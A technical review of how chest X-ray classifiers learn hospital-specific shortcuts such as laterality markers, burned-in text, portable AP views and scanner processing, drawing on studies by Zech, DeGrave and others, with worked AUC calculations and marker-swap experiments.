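# Removing hospital tokens and text markers from chest radiograph classifiers

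## Chest radiographs, their markers and the classifiers trained on them

A chest radiograph is an X-ray image of the lungs, heart and ribs. It is one of the most common imaging tests in medicine, and doctors order it to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. From 2017 on, several hospitals released large archives of old radiographs for research, and computer scientists used them to train classifiers, which are neural networks that take in an image and output a probability for each disease.

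Besides anatomy, a chest radiograph contains a letter showing which side is the patient's left, sometimes a line of text naming the ward, and contrast typical of one manufacturer's machine. Hospitals also differ in what share of their patients are ill. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising the hospital, and experiments since 2018 have shown that some do. Such a classifier is likely to do worse at hospitals whose images it was not trained on. Fixes range from painting over the markers to changing how the network is trained.

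### From the detector to a file a network can read

An X-ray tube sends a short pulse through the patient onto a detector, which measures how much of the beam arrives at each point. Air in the lungs lets most of the beam through, while bone and fluid absorb more of it. In computed radiography (CR), the detector is a phosphor plate that a laser reader scans afterwards; in digital radiography (DX), a flat panel turns the beam into an electrical signal directly. Noise and sharpness vary with the detector, and dose and tube distance vary with local habit. The resulting differences between images are acquisition traits, meaning image properties that come from the equipment, settings, positioning and processing rather than from the patient's disease.

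The detector's raw signal has little contrast and is hard to read, so the manufacturer's software compresses its range, sharpens edges, suppresses noise and sets the contrast. Manufacturers do this differently, and hospitals adjust the settings to their radiologists' preferences, so images of the same chest from two systems differ in texture. These differences affect every pixel, including those in the lungs, so painting over a corner of the image does not remove them.

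Some chest radiographs contain burned-in text, which is writing stored as pixels in the image itself. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how this text is added at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The imaging machine overwrites some pixels to display orientation, patient position or the time of capture before it sends the image to the hospital's picture archive. The archive never holds a clean copy, so nobody can recover what lay under the letters. The hospital file format, DICOM, also has a header for metadata such as the manufacturer and the date. A researcher can delete the header, but this doesn't remove the burned-in text.

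Preparing radiographs for publication also leaves marks on them. To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues used text recognition to find dates and patient identifiers and blacked out the pixels around them, while keeping text of radiological use. Annotators then checked 6,900 radiographs and sent 180 to a second review, often because the text named a place in the hospital, such as "MICU" (the medical intensive care unit), or contained obscure notes on technique, such as "prt rr slot 11". None of the 180 contained private information. A public image can therefore still show that the patient was in intensive care, and it may have black boxes wherever that hospital prints its dates.

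DICOM images can hold up to 16 bits per pixel, while a common JPEG holds 8, or 256 grey levels, and the collections converted from one to the other in different ways. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) used the default display window in the header (a range of values outside which everything becomes pure black or pure white) and shrank images of roughly 2,000 × 3,000 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) also used the window where the header had one, but kept the full resolution and discarded images stored as negatives. Johnson and colleagues inverted the negatives instead. They also rescaled each image so that its lowest and highest values spanned the full grey range, then equalised the histogram, which reassigns grey levels so that each occurs about equally often.

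Stretching has a side effect. Suppose white text has the value 4,095 and the brightest bone 3,000. After stretching to 0–255 the bone lands at about 187; without the text it would land at 255. A label in one corner can thus darken the whole picture. (Histogram equalisation afterwards mostly undoes this, but not every collection applies it.)

The last step before training is to shrink the images again. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, resized all of theirs to 224 × 224 pixels. A small nodule loses most of its detail at that size, but a letter 150 pixels tall on a 3,000-pixel image is still about 11 pixels tall, which is enough to tell an L from an R.

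### Markers, views and portable films

A laterality marker is a letter or metal token in the image field that shows the patient's left or right side. Radiographers, who take the images, traditionally lay a lead L or R on the detector, where it blocks the beam and leaves a white letter. This letter is recorded during the exposure and goes through the manufacturer's processing with the rest of the image. Many hospitals now add the letter digitally at the console instead. Markers are a safety measure, because a doctor who trusts a flipped image may put a needle into the wrong lung. Software can flip a digital image with a click, and anatomy doesn't always reveal the correct side because a few people have their heart on the right.

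Markers differ in font, size and corner, mostly according to local practice, and some include the radiographer's initials. A hospital token is a marker, label or text whose style or position is particular to one hospital. For example, a boxed R at the upper left is a token if only one hospital in the data uses it, but a plain R is not. Dack and Dai (2025) compared four large public collections in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* and note that such artefacts are mostly in the top two corners.

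The patient's position also changes how the heart appears. For a back-to-front (PA, posteroanterior) view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back. For a front-to-back (AP, anteroposterior) view, the detector is behind the patient. The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a network trained on few AP images may mistake this enlargement for heart disease.

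The standard examination is a PA view taken with the patient standing. If a patient is not well enough to stand, a radiographer brings a mobile machine to the bedside and takes an AP view with the patient sitting up or lying down in bed. These images are called portables. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, they made up 31,838 of the 39,574 radiographs that Zech and colleagues could classify as portable or not. Of the portables whose department was known, 93% came from inpatient wards and the rest from the emergency department.

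A burned-in "AP PORTABLE" marker is a fair predictor of disease even without the lungs, because AP views are associated with severe illness. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) gathered images from publications and websites. Among those with a known outcome, 53 of 120 PA views came from patients who needed intensive care at some point, compared with 58 of 64 AP views and 89 of 100 AP views taken with the patient lying down. Published cases are not a representative sample of patients, so the exact proportions mean little, but hospital data show a similar pattern. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) found that in a dataset from Valencian hospitals, signs of COVID-19 were least common in erect PA views and most common in AP views.

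### Training a classifier and scoring it

Most of the classifiers here are convolutional networks. Such a network passes the image through many layers of small filters. Each filter slides across its input and responds to one local pattern: edges in the early layers, combinations of edges later on. The last layer condenses the responses into a number p between 0 and 1. Training compares p with the label y, which is 1 for disease and 0 otherwise, through the cross-entropy loss

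−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a diseased patient, p = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and p = 0.1 a loss of 2.30. The filter weights usually come from a network already trained on everyday photographs. After each batch of images, the training program shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and it repeats this over the whole training set, often several times. The loss formula does not refer to lungs, so the classifier can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, wherever it lies in the image.

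Researchers divide the data into a training part, a tuning part for choosing settings, and a test part held back until the end. Zech and colleagues split theirs 70/10/20 by patient, so that no patient at NIH or Mount Sinai had images in more than one part.

Two scores, the AUC and F1, recur in this report. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. If three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then 11 of the 12 possible pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong) and the AUC is 0.92. F1 depends on the threshold above which the classifier flags a patient as ill. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three people, two of whom are ill. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 2/3. Its recall, the share of ill people it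 flags, is also 2/3, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises precision to 3/4, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.86, but doesn't change the AUC.

F1 also depends on the disease rate. If there were ten times as many healthy patients with the same distribution of scores, the AUC would still be 0.92, but F1 at the 0.5 threshold would drop from 0.67 to 0.27. This makes F1 scores hard to compare between hospitals with different disease rates.

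An internal test uses new images from the training hospitals, and an external test uses images from other hospitals. If a token is correlated with pneumonia in the training data, it normally will be in the internal test too, so a classifier that relies on the token will score very well on that test.

### The public collections

Nearly all the experiments draw on the same few collections.

| Collection | Origin | Size | File format | Labels | Described by |
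|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, US, 1992–2015 | 112,120 frontal images, 30,805 patients | PNG, 1,024 × 1,024 | Text mining of reports | Wang and colleagues |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US, 2002–2017 | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | JPEG | Rules applied to reports | Irvin and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 images, 227,827 studies | DICOM, and 8-bit JPEG | Two rule-based tools applied to reports | Johnson and colleagues |
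| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | Over 160,000 images, 67,000 patients | PNG | Physicians read 27% of reports, a network the rest | Bustos and colleagues |
| RSNA set | Sample of the NIH images | 30,000 frontal images | DICOM, 1,024 × 1,024 | Radiologists marked the images | Shih and colleagues |
| GitHub COVID-19 collection | Papers and websites, 26 countries | 679 frontal images, 412 people | Varies with the publisher | Clinical notes, read by hand | Cohen and colleagues |
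| BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 11 hospitals, Valencian region, Spain, 2020 | 1,311 patients | 16-bit PNG | Network applied to reports, plus laboratory tests | de la Iglesia Vayá and colleagues |

The patients also differ between the datasets. The NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital whose patients enrol in clinical trials, and many of those in the dataset had advanced lung disease, according to the NIH release notice. The Boston images come from people admitted to an emergency department.

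In the four large collections, most labels were extracted from radiologists' written reports rather than from a new reading of the images, and the software that extracts them makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested their software against hand-annotated reports and found that its F1 score for pneumonia was 0.88 on NIH reports but only 0.57 on reports from Indiana. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) includes an "uncertain" label, which for pneumonia applies to 15,658 studies, compared with 4,576 labelled positive. Pneumonia is difficult to label partly because it is a clinical diagnosis, based on symptoms and laboratory tests as well as the image.

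For a 2018 competition, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had radiologists draw boxes around suspicious areas on chest radiographs, according to the dataset card by Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*. *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* reports that the labelled portion of the RSNA set has 6,012 images with pneumonia, 8,851 normal images and 11,821 with some other abnormality. All of them are NIH images, as are those in ChestX-ray14, so testing a classifier on the RSNA set after training it on ChestX-ray14 is not an external test.

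The COVID-19 collections were assembled quickly. The GitHub collection had 123 frontal images when Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020) first described it that March in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, and 679 by September, 468 of them showing COVID-19. Volunteers and scripts extracted the images from web pages and PDF files, and the compilers acknowledged in the later paper that they had no control over what happened to an image between the hospital archive and the page. The images came from dozens of hospitals and passed through publishers before reaching the dataset. BIMCV-COVID-19+ is more uniform. In *BIMCV COVID-19+*, de la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues (2020) included every patient in the region's records who tested positive between late February and mid-April 2020, and they removed or cropped out personal details burned into some images.

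Neither collection has many healthy controls. Everyone in BIMCV-COVID-19+ had tested positive, and Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues counted about 20 images without findings among some 650 in the GitHub collection. Anyone who wanted images of healthy lungs for training had to get them from another source.

### Shortcuts, and how chest drains differ from hospital traces

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Hospital tokens, acquisition traits and traces of treatment can all be shortcuts. The best-known treatment trace is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let air out when a lung has collapsed (pneumothorax).

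In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained pneumothorax classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on different sets of images. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 when every collapsed lung in the test set had a drain and 0.77 when none did. The classifier therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom it would be most useful, since patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

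The gap persisted at another hospital, where the same classifiers reached 0.81 on NIH images with drains and 0.66 on those without. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so this shortcut works across hospitals, and an external test that mixes treated and untreated patients will not expose it. A hospital token, by contrast, predicts pneumonia only because of which patients happened to be in the training data. At a new hospital, the token is missing or goes with a different disease rate. Portable films fall between the two, because most hospitals take bedside AP views of very ill patients but differ in how many less ill patients get them.

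## How the hospital comes to stand in for the disease

In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed how a classifier can exploit differences in pneumonia rates between the hospitals that supplied its training images. They used 158,323 frontal radiographs from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia label applied to 1.2% of the 112,120 images from the NIH, 34.2% of the 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 1.0% of the 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

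They trained the same convolutional network, DenseNet-121, once on NIH images, once on Mount Sinai images and once on both together, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
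| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the pooled classifier scores 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on the NIH's, yet 0.931 on the two groups mixed together. It is hardly better within either hospital than the classifier trained on that hospital alone. The extra accuracy must come from comparisons between a patient at one hospital and a patient at the other.

With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in the mixed test set, the pooled classifier correctly clears 71% of the patients without pneumonia. When the threshold is set separately for each hospital to catch 95% of its cases, the classifier correctly clears 45% of the patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 23% at the NIH and 23% in Indiana.

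### Ranking patients by hospital alone

Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Let TPR be the share of diseased test images that come from Mount Sinai, and FPR the share of healthy test images that do. Now draw one diseased and one healthy image at random. The rule orders them correctly if the diseased one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, which has probability TPR(1 − FPR). If both come from the same hospital, the rule ties them, and a tie counts as half. Hence

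AUC = TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR·FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2.

The mixed test set has 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 22,062 NIH images. At rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, about 2,869 of the former and 265 of the latter have the pneumonia label. So TPR is 2,869/3,134, or about 0.92, FPR is 5,519/27,316, or about 0.20, and the AUC is about 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran this rule on the actual test images and got 0.861. (The small gap arises because 34.2% is the rate in the whole Mount Sinai collection. The accuracy figures for its test images imply a rate nearer 36%, which brings the formula to about 0.86.)

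The same bookkeeping can explain the 0.931. Of all diseased–healthy pairs, 73.1% match a diseased Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, 18.5% lie within Mount Sinai and 6.7% within the NIH. Suppose a classifier ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, but within each hospital does as well as the pooled classifier did. Its AUC would be

0.731 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733 ≈ 0.929.

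Zech and colleagues do not publish this breakdown, and a different pattern of scores could produce the same total. But given the AUCs within each hospital, the pooled classifier must have ordered about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. The rule that uses no information from the lungs orders about the same share correctly.

Even a classifier trained at one hospital can score higher on a mixed test set than on either hospital alone. The Mount Sinai classifier was trained without NIH images, yet it scored 0.862 on the mixed set, compared with 0.802 and 0.717 on the separate hospitals. It presumably gave Mount Sinai's patients higher scores on average, either because their lungs looked worse or because more of them had portable films. In the extreme case, where all the diseased images come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, as in several early COVID-19 datasets, the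 hospital-only rule classifies every image correctly (TPR = 1, FPR = 0).

### Why training leads to this rule

Identifying the hospital can reduce a network's loss by a third without any information from the lungs. A network with no information does best by giving every patient the overall pneumonia rate in the NIH and Mount Sinai data, 10.3%, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.33. If it is given only the hospital, it can output 0.342 for Mount Sinai and 0.012 for the NIH, which reduces the loss to 0.22.

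A network that uses both the hospital and the lung findings can best combine them with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the odds of pneumonia at the hospital by the likelihood ratio of the findings. This ratio is how many times more common the findings are with pneumonia than without it. The odds of pneumonia are 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH. An NIH patient with suspicious lungs and a likelihood ratio of 10 therefore has odds of 0.12, a probability of 11%. A Mount Sinai patient with fairly clear lungs and a likelihood ratio of 0.3 has odds of 0.16, a probability of 13%. The classifier ranks the patient with the clearer lungs higher, and both probabilities are right as long as new patients come from these two hospitals at these rates.

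Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training calibrates a network's scores to the disease rate of each group it can recognise. Calibration here means that, in every group, 30% of patients who score 0.3 have the disease. Each group's average score must then equal its disease rate, so groups with different rates need different scores for the same findings.

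One experiment tested chest drains rather than hospitals. In its training set, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others had none. A DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.226, far worse than chance, on images that broke it. Recalibrating the scores separately for images with and without a drain, as if both groups had the same disease rate, brought both AUCs to 0.73. The network had therefore learned something about collapsed lungs, but the drain had more influence on its scores. With only 100 test images, the exact values are uncertain, and the recalibration works only if someone knows which images contain a drain.

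### The drop at Indiana

Zech and colleagues stress that the pooled classifier's AUC fell from 0.931 on the mixed internal test to 0.815 at Indiana. This large and statistically significant drop shows that the mixed internal test overestimated how well the classifier would perform elsewhere. It does not mean that pooling the hospitals made the classifier worse, since the pooled classifier's AUC at Indiana was higher than those of the two single-hospital classifiers and no lower than its own AUC within either training hospital.

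Indiana is also a weak test, since only 39 of its 3,807 images have the pneumonia label. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and neither single-hospital classifier did significantly worse there than at its own hospital. The transfers between the NIH and Mount Sinai, with many more cases, are better evidence that accuracy drops at a new hospital. The NIH classifier fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai classifier from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Their probabilities transferred even worse than their rankings. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 10.4 for the NIH classifier at Mount Sinai and 0.047 for the Mount Sinai classifier at the NIH.

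Hospital tokens may not have caused these drops, because the patients also differed. Mount Sinai's patients averaged 63 years old, compared with 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images were bedside films of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

The labels also meant different things. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the reports, and the NIH used rule-based software. Mount Sinai used software trained on hand-labelled reports, which counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility. The preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a check of this software on 122 reports. The software found 34 of the 41 that people had marked as pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. The hand-marked rate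 was therefore 34%, the same as Mount Sinai's overall rate, so software errors probably didn't create the high rate there. The broad definition and the severity of illness at Mount Sinai are likelier reasons, but the researchers say they could not fully assess what caused the differences between hospitals.

### Changing only the pneumonia rates

To isolate the effect of each hospital's pneumonia rate, Zech and colleagues drew five training and test cohorts from the same two hospitals. Each cohort had 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates for men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The hospital-only column below comes from the formula above, and the other AUCs are published results.

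| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

When the rates were equal, the internal and Indiana results were nearly the same. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. This pattern is the strongest evidence in the study, because the hospitals' differences in patient age, labelling and equipment were present in all five cohorts and can't explain it by themselves.

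Each internal gain over the balanced cohort is significant, but the losses at Indiana are less certain. The published tests compare internal with external accuracy within each cohort, so they don't directly compare 0.641 with 0.732, and with 39 cases the intervals overlap. Still, all four unbalanced classifiers scored below the balanced one there.

Adding a fixed bonus to the pneumonia score for each hospital would not explain why networks trained on the unbalanced cohorts do worse at Indiana, because every Indiana image would get the same bonus and the ranking would not change. The bonus may vary from image to image regardless of disease, because Indiana's images resemble Mount Sinai's to varying degrees in features such as contrast or framing. Alternatively, the network may learn less about pneumonia from the unbalanced cohorts. At a pneumonia rate of 0.1%, one hospital contributes only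 about 10 cases, so almost all the pneumonia images come from the other hospital. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A harsher test changes the association between hospital and disease instead of removing it. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built a chest X-ray task in which the link between site and disease differed between training and testing. They also made a toy version in which a network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two, and a small box indicated the class by which bottom corner it was in. When they swapped the corners, the AUC of an ordinarily trained network fell to 0, meaning that it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images in the wrong order.

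### How well a network recognises the hospital

This can happen only because the hospital is easy to recognise. Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the source of images from all three systems, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). Accuracy was lower for Indiana, at 737 of 771 (95.6%), perhaps because the training set had far fewer Indiana images. The features the network computed varied more with the hospital than with pneumonia.

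The researchers used activation maps to see which parts of an image the network relied on to identify the hospital. The network's last convolutional layer divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and the researchers calculated the probability that the image came from the NIH based on each region alone. Across 100 NIH images, this probability was at least 95% for an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions, with a range of 21 to 49. The corners contributed most, and in individual images the maps highlighted the metal laterality marker.

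So the marker helps identify the hospital but doesn't seem to be necessary. The paper suggests that differences in acquisition, processing or file compression also identify it. However, a companion post by a co-author, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, points out that each region in the maps also reflects pixels beyond its borders, because every layer of filters widens the area that feeds into it. A region next to a marker may therefore be responding to the marker, so the count of 35.7 doesn't prove that there are that many independent traces. Finding out requires removing the markers and testing again.

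### Departments within one hospital

Training and using a classifier at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable film, and it correctly identified all 5,805 films from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. They found out why only by looking through the images afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images inverted, with air white instead of black, and those images had distinctive text marking the side and the use of a portable machine.

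Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), but knowing the department could have helped a pneumonia classifier only slightly. If the test images had these rates, ranking them by department alone would give an AUC of about 0.51, because the rates are similar and few of the images came from the emergency department. The department would matter more if the images came from, say, an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic. *RoentMod* (2025) also uses this contrast as an example of how shortcuts arise inside one institution.

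The companion post shows what such a shortcut might look like in a classifier trained on NIH images. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the activation map highlighted the heart, the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker. For another, whose film came from a regular machine, the marker lowered the score. The classifier gave one patient with suspected pneumonia a probability of 5%, higher than for 97.5% of the images, but the map assigned negative values to two of the most suspicious areas of the lung and the largest positive values to the bottom edge of the picture. The examples are hand-picked, and the author could not measure how often this happens because the NIH data do not record which films are portable.

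Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of patient and hospital variables on fracture detection in hip X-rays, in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Their networks, trained on images from 11 scanners, identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 but fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. They then chose test patients without fractures to resemble those with fractures. Matching the two groups on age and sex gave a fracture AUC of 0.76. Matching on all patient variables, including body mass index and recent falls, reduced it to 0.67. Also matching on scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables reduced it to 0.52, no better than chance.

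That result is specific to the classifier. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on another group's hip fracture classifier, its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer variables to match on. A network that recognises fractures very well may gain little from information about the scanner. The companion post makes a similar guess about chest images, that its classifier used the edges and labels more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart because pneumonia is harder to see.

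Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) have since applied the matching idea to MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from a single hospital. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, they used discharge summaries from earlier admissions to estimate how likely each finding was before the patient had the X-ray. When they paired patients with and without the finding who had nearly the same prior probability, the classifiers' accuracy dropped substantially. The drop is consistent with a network inferring from the image how ill a patient already was. But they note that it could also occur because, among high-risk patients, those with and without the disease may be harder to tell apart.

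## Testing a classifier by swapping, inserting and removing markers

Editing a marker directly tests whether a classifier uses it, while an activation map can suggest that it does. If the disease score changes when a different letter replaces the one in the corner and the lungs stay the same, the edit caused the change.

### The swap test

The test needs one image of a patient with the disease and one of a patient without it, each with a marker typical of its source.

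1. Run the classifier on both images and convert each predicted probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Cut out a rectangle around each marker, swap the two rectangles and run the classifier again. Record how much the log odds of each image changed.
3. Go back to the original images and swap randomly placed rectangles of the same size, n times, recording the change each time.
4. Count the random swaps that moved the log odds further in the expected direction than the marker swap did. If there are r of them, the empirical p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1).

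Log odds are the number the network computes just before its last step, which converts that number to a probability between 0 and 1. When the probability is near 0 or 1, even a large change in the log odds changes it only slightly. For example, a rise in probability from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 100 and adds 4.6 to the log odds.

The random swaps are needed because pasting anything into an image leaves edges and may cover anatomy, either of which can change the score. Adding 1 to both r and n counts the marker swap itself as one of the possible results, so the p-value is never zero. With 1,000 random swaps, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001.

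Most random patches contain no writing, however, so they can't distinguish a classifier that has learned the hospital's marker from one that reacts to any unfamiliar letter. Pasting in a marker from another image of the same source would control for this. A swap also removes one marker and adds another at the same time, so only testing the two edits separately can show which one changed the prediction.

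### COVID-19 classifiers that failed on each other's data

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used this test on COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021). Several groups had reported very accurate classifiers trained on COVID-19 images from one source and non-COVID-19 images from another. DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 in the same way on each of two datasets and tested each trained model on both.

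| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Source of COVID-19 images | GitHub collection | BIMCV-COVID-19+ |
| Source of other images | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
| All images | 112,528 | 97,866 |
| COVID-19 images | 312 | 1,596 |
| AP views in the COVID-19 source | 26% | 58% |
| AP views in the other source | 40% | 5% |
| AUC, trained and tested on this dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC, trained on this dataset, tested on the other | 0.76 | 0.70 |

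The classifier trained on Dataset I lost about half of its accuracy above the chance level of 0.5 when tested on the other dataset, and the one trained on Dataset II lost about 60%. The researchers had expected Dataset II to cause less trouble because its images all came from one region of Spain and the same team had published both of its source collections, PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+. But PadChest comes from a single hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and they cover different years.

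The view alone is a strong shortcut in Dataset II. When the formula for ranking patients by hospital alone is applied to the view, a rule that scores every AP image above every PA image would have an AUC of about 0.77. The same rule would have an AUC of about 0.43 on Dataset I, where AP views are more common among the images without COVID-19. Learning this shortcut from the Spanish images in Dataset II would therefore make a classifier do worse on Dataset I.

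DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Smaller networks, which have less capacity to memorise quirks of the training data, showed it too. The labels might also have differed in meaning, because published images tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. After training on these labels, the internal AUC was 0.973 and the external AUC 0.74, a drop only a little smaller than before.

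Even the external AUCs may partly reflect shortcuts. Networks trained to recognise the view or the patient's sex reached AUCs of at least 0.949 on both datasets, and either trait could help a classifier at a new hospital if it is also associated with COVID-19 there. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their classifiers' performance, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share in any of the experiments.

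### Finding candidates with saliency maps and a CycleGAN

Before editing anything, someone has to decide what to edit. DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, which give each pixel a value for its influence on the score. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image x with a reference image x′, here a COVID-negative image from the training set. It blends x′ gradually into x and measures how sensitive the score f is to each pixel i along the way:

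φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

Here α runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the image), and E is the average over many references and values of α. A pixel gets a large value if it differs from the reference and the score is sensitive to it.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that authors had drawn on the published images in the GitHub collection. In one COVID-19 image, the bottom corners stood out most, and in another, only the diaphragm did.

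The second method was a CycleGAN, a set of networks that learns to convert images from one group into another without matched pairs. One generator, G, turns COVID-negative images into images that look COVID-positive, and another, F, does the reverse. Two other networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to produce images that these networks classify as real. Training also penalises the difference between an original image X and the result of converting it there and back, ‖F(G(X)) − X‖₁, which discourages unnecessary changes.

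To make an image look COVID-positive, the generator made the lungs more opaque, which is a genuine sign of the disease. The generators also often added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness at the image borders. When the researchers gave the converted images to the classifiers, the AUC for the original labels fell from 0.991 to 0.14 on Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 on Dataset II. The classifiers ranked most pairs of positive and negative images in the wrong order, so the generators must have altered most of the features the classifiers used. Because the generators changed lungs and markers together, this experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

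### What the swaps showed

The manual edits separate these features. The table gives every edit in the preprint, with log odds converted to probabilities.

| Edit | Log odds | Predicted probability of COVID-19 | Empirical p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | −13.86 to −0.01 | 0.0001% to 49.8% | 0.005 |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% | 0.001 |
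| Negative image, shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 to −4.77 | 0.001% to 0.8% | 0.005 |
| Second negative image, shoulders moved | −8.75 to −3.33 | 0.02% to 3.5% | 0.007 |
| Negative image, swap of a marker the map had not highlighted | −1.78 to −1.77 | 14.4% to 14.6% | 0.251 |
| Positive image, swap of a marker the map had not highlighted | 6.26 to 6.35 | 99.8% to 99.8% | 0.900 |

In the first row, a change of +13.85 raises the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%, although nothing in the lungs has changed. The opposite swap, a change of −5.63, divides the odds by nearly 280 but still leaves the probability at 98.8%.

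The shoulder edit tests the effect of positioning. The shoulders tended to be at the upper border of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. The researchers copied a negative image's collarbones and shoulders into its top corners, which raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 6.57 according to the caption, although the outputs printed beside the images differ by 6.47. This increase was also larger than those from nearly all of 1,000 random patches, but the edited image's predicted probability of COVID-19 was still below 1%.

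A p-value of 0.005 with 1,000 random patches means that four of them raised the score more than the marker did. Some of those four may have overlapped the marker. For the positive image, no random patch lowered the score as much as swapping the marker did.

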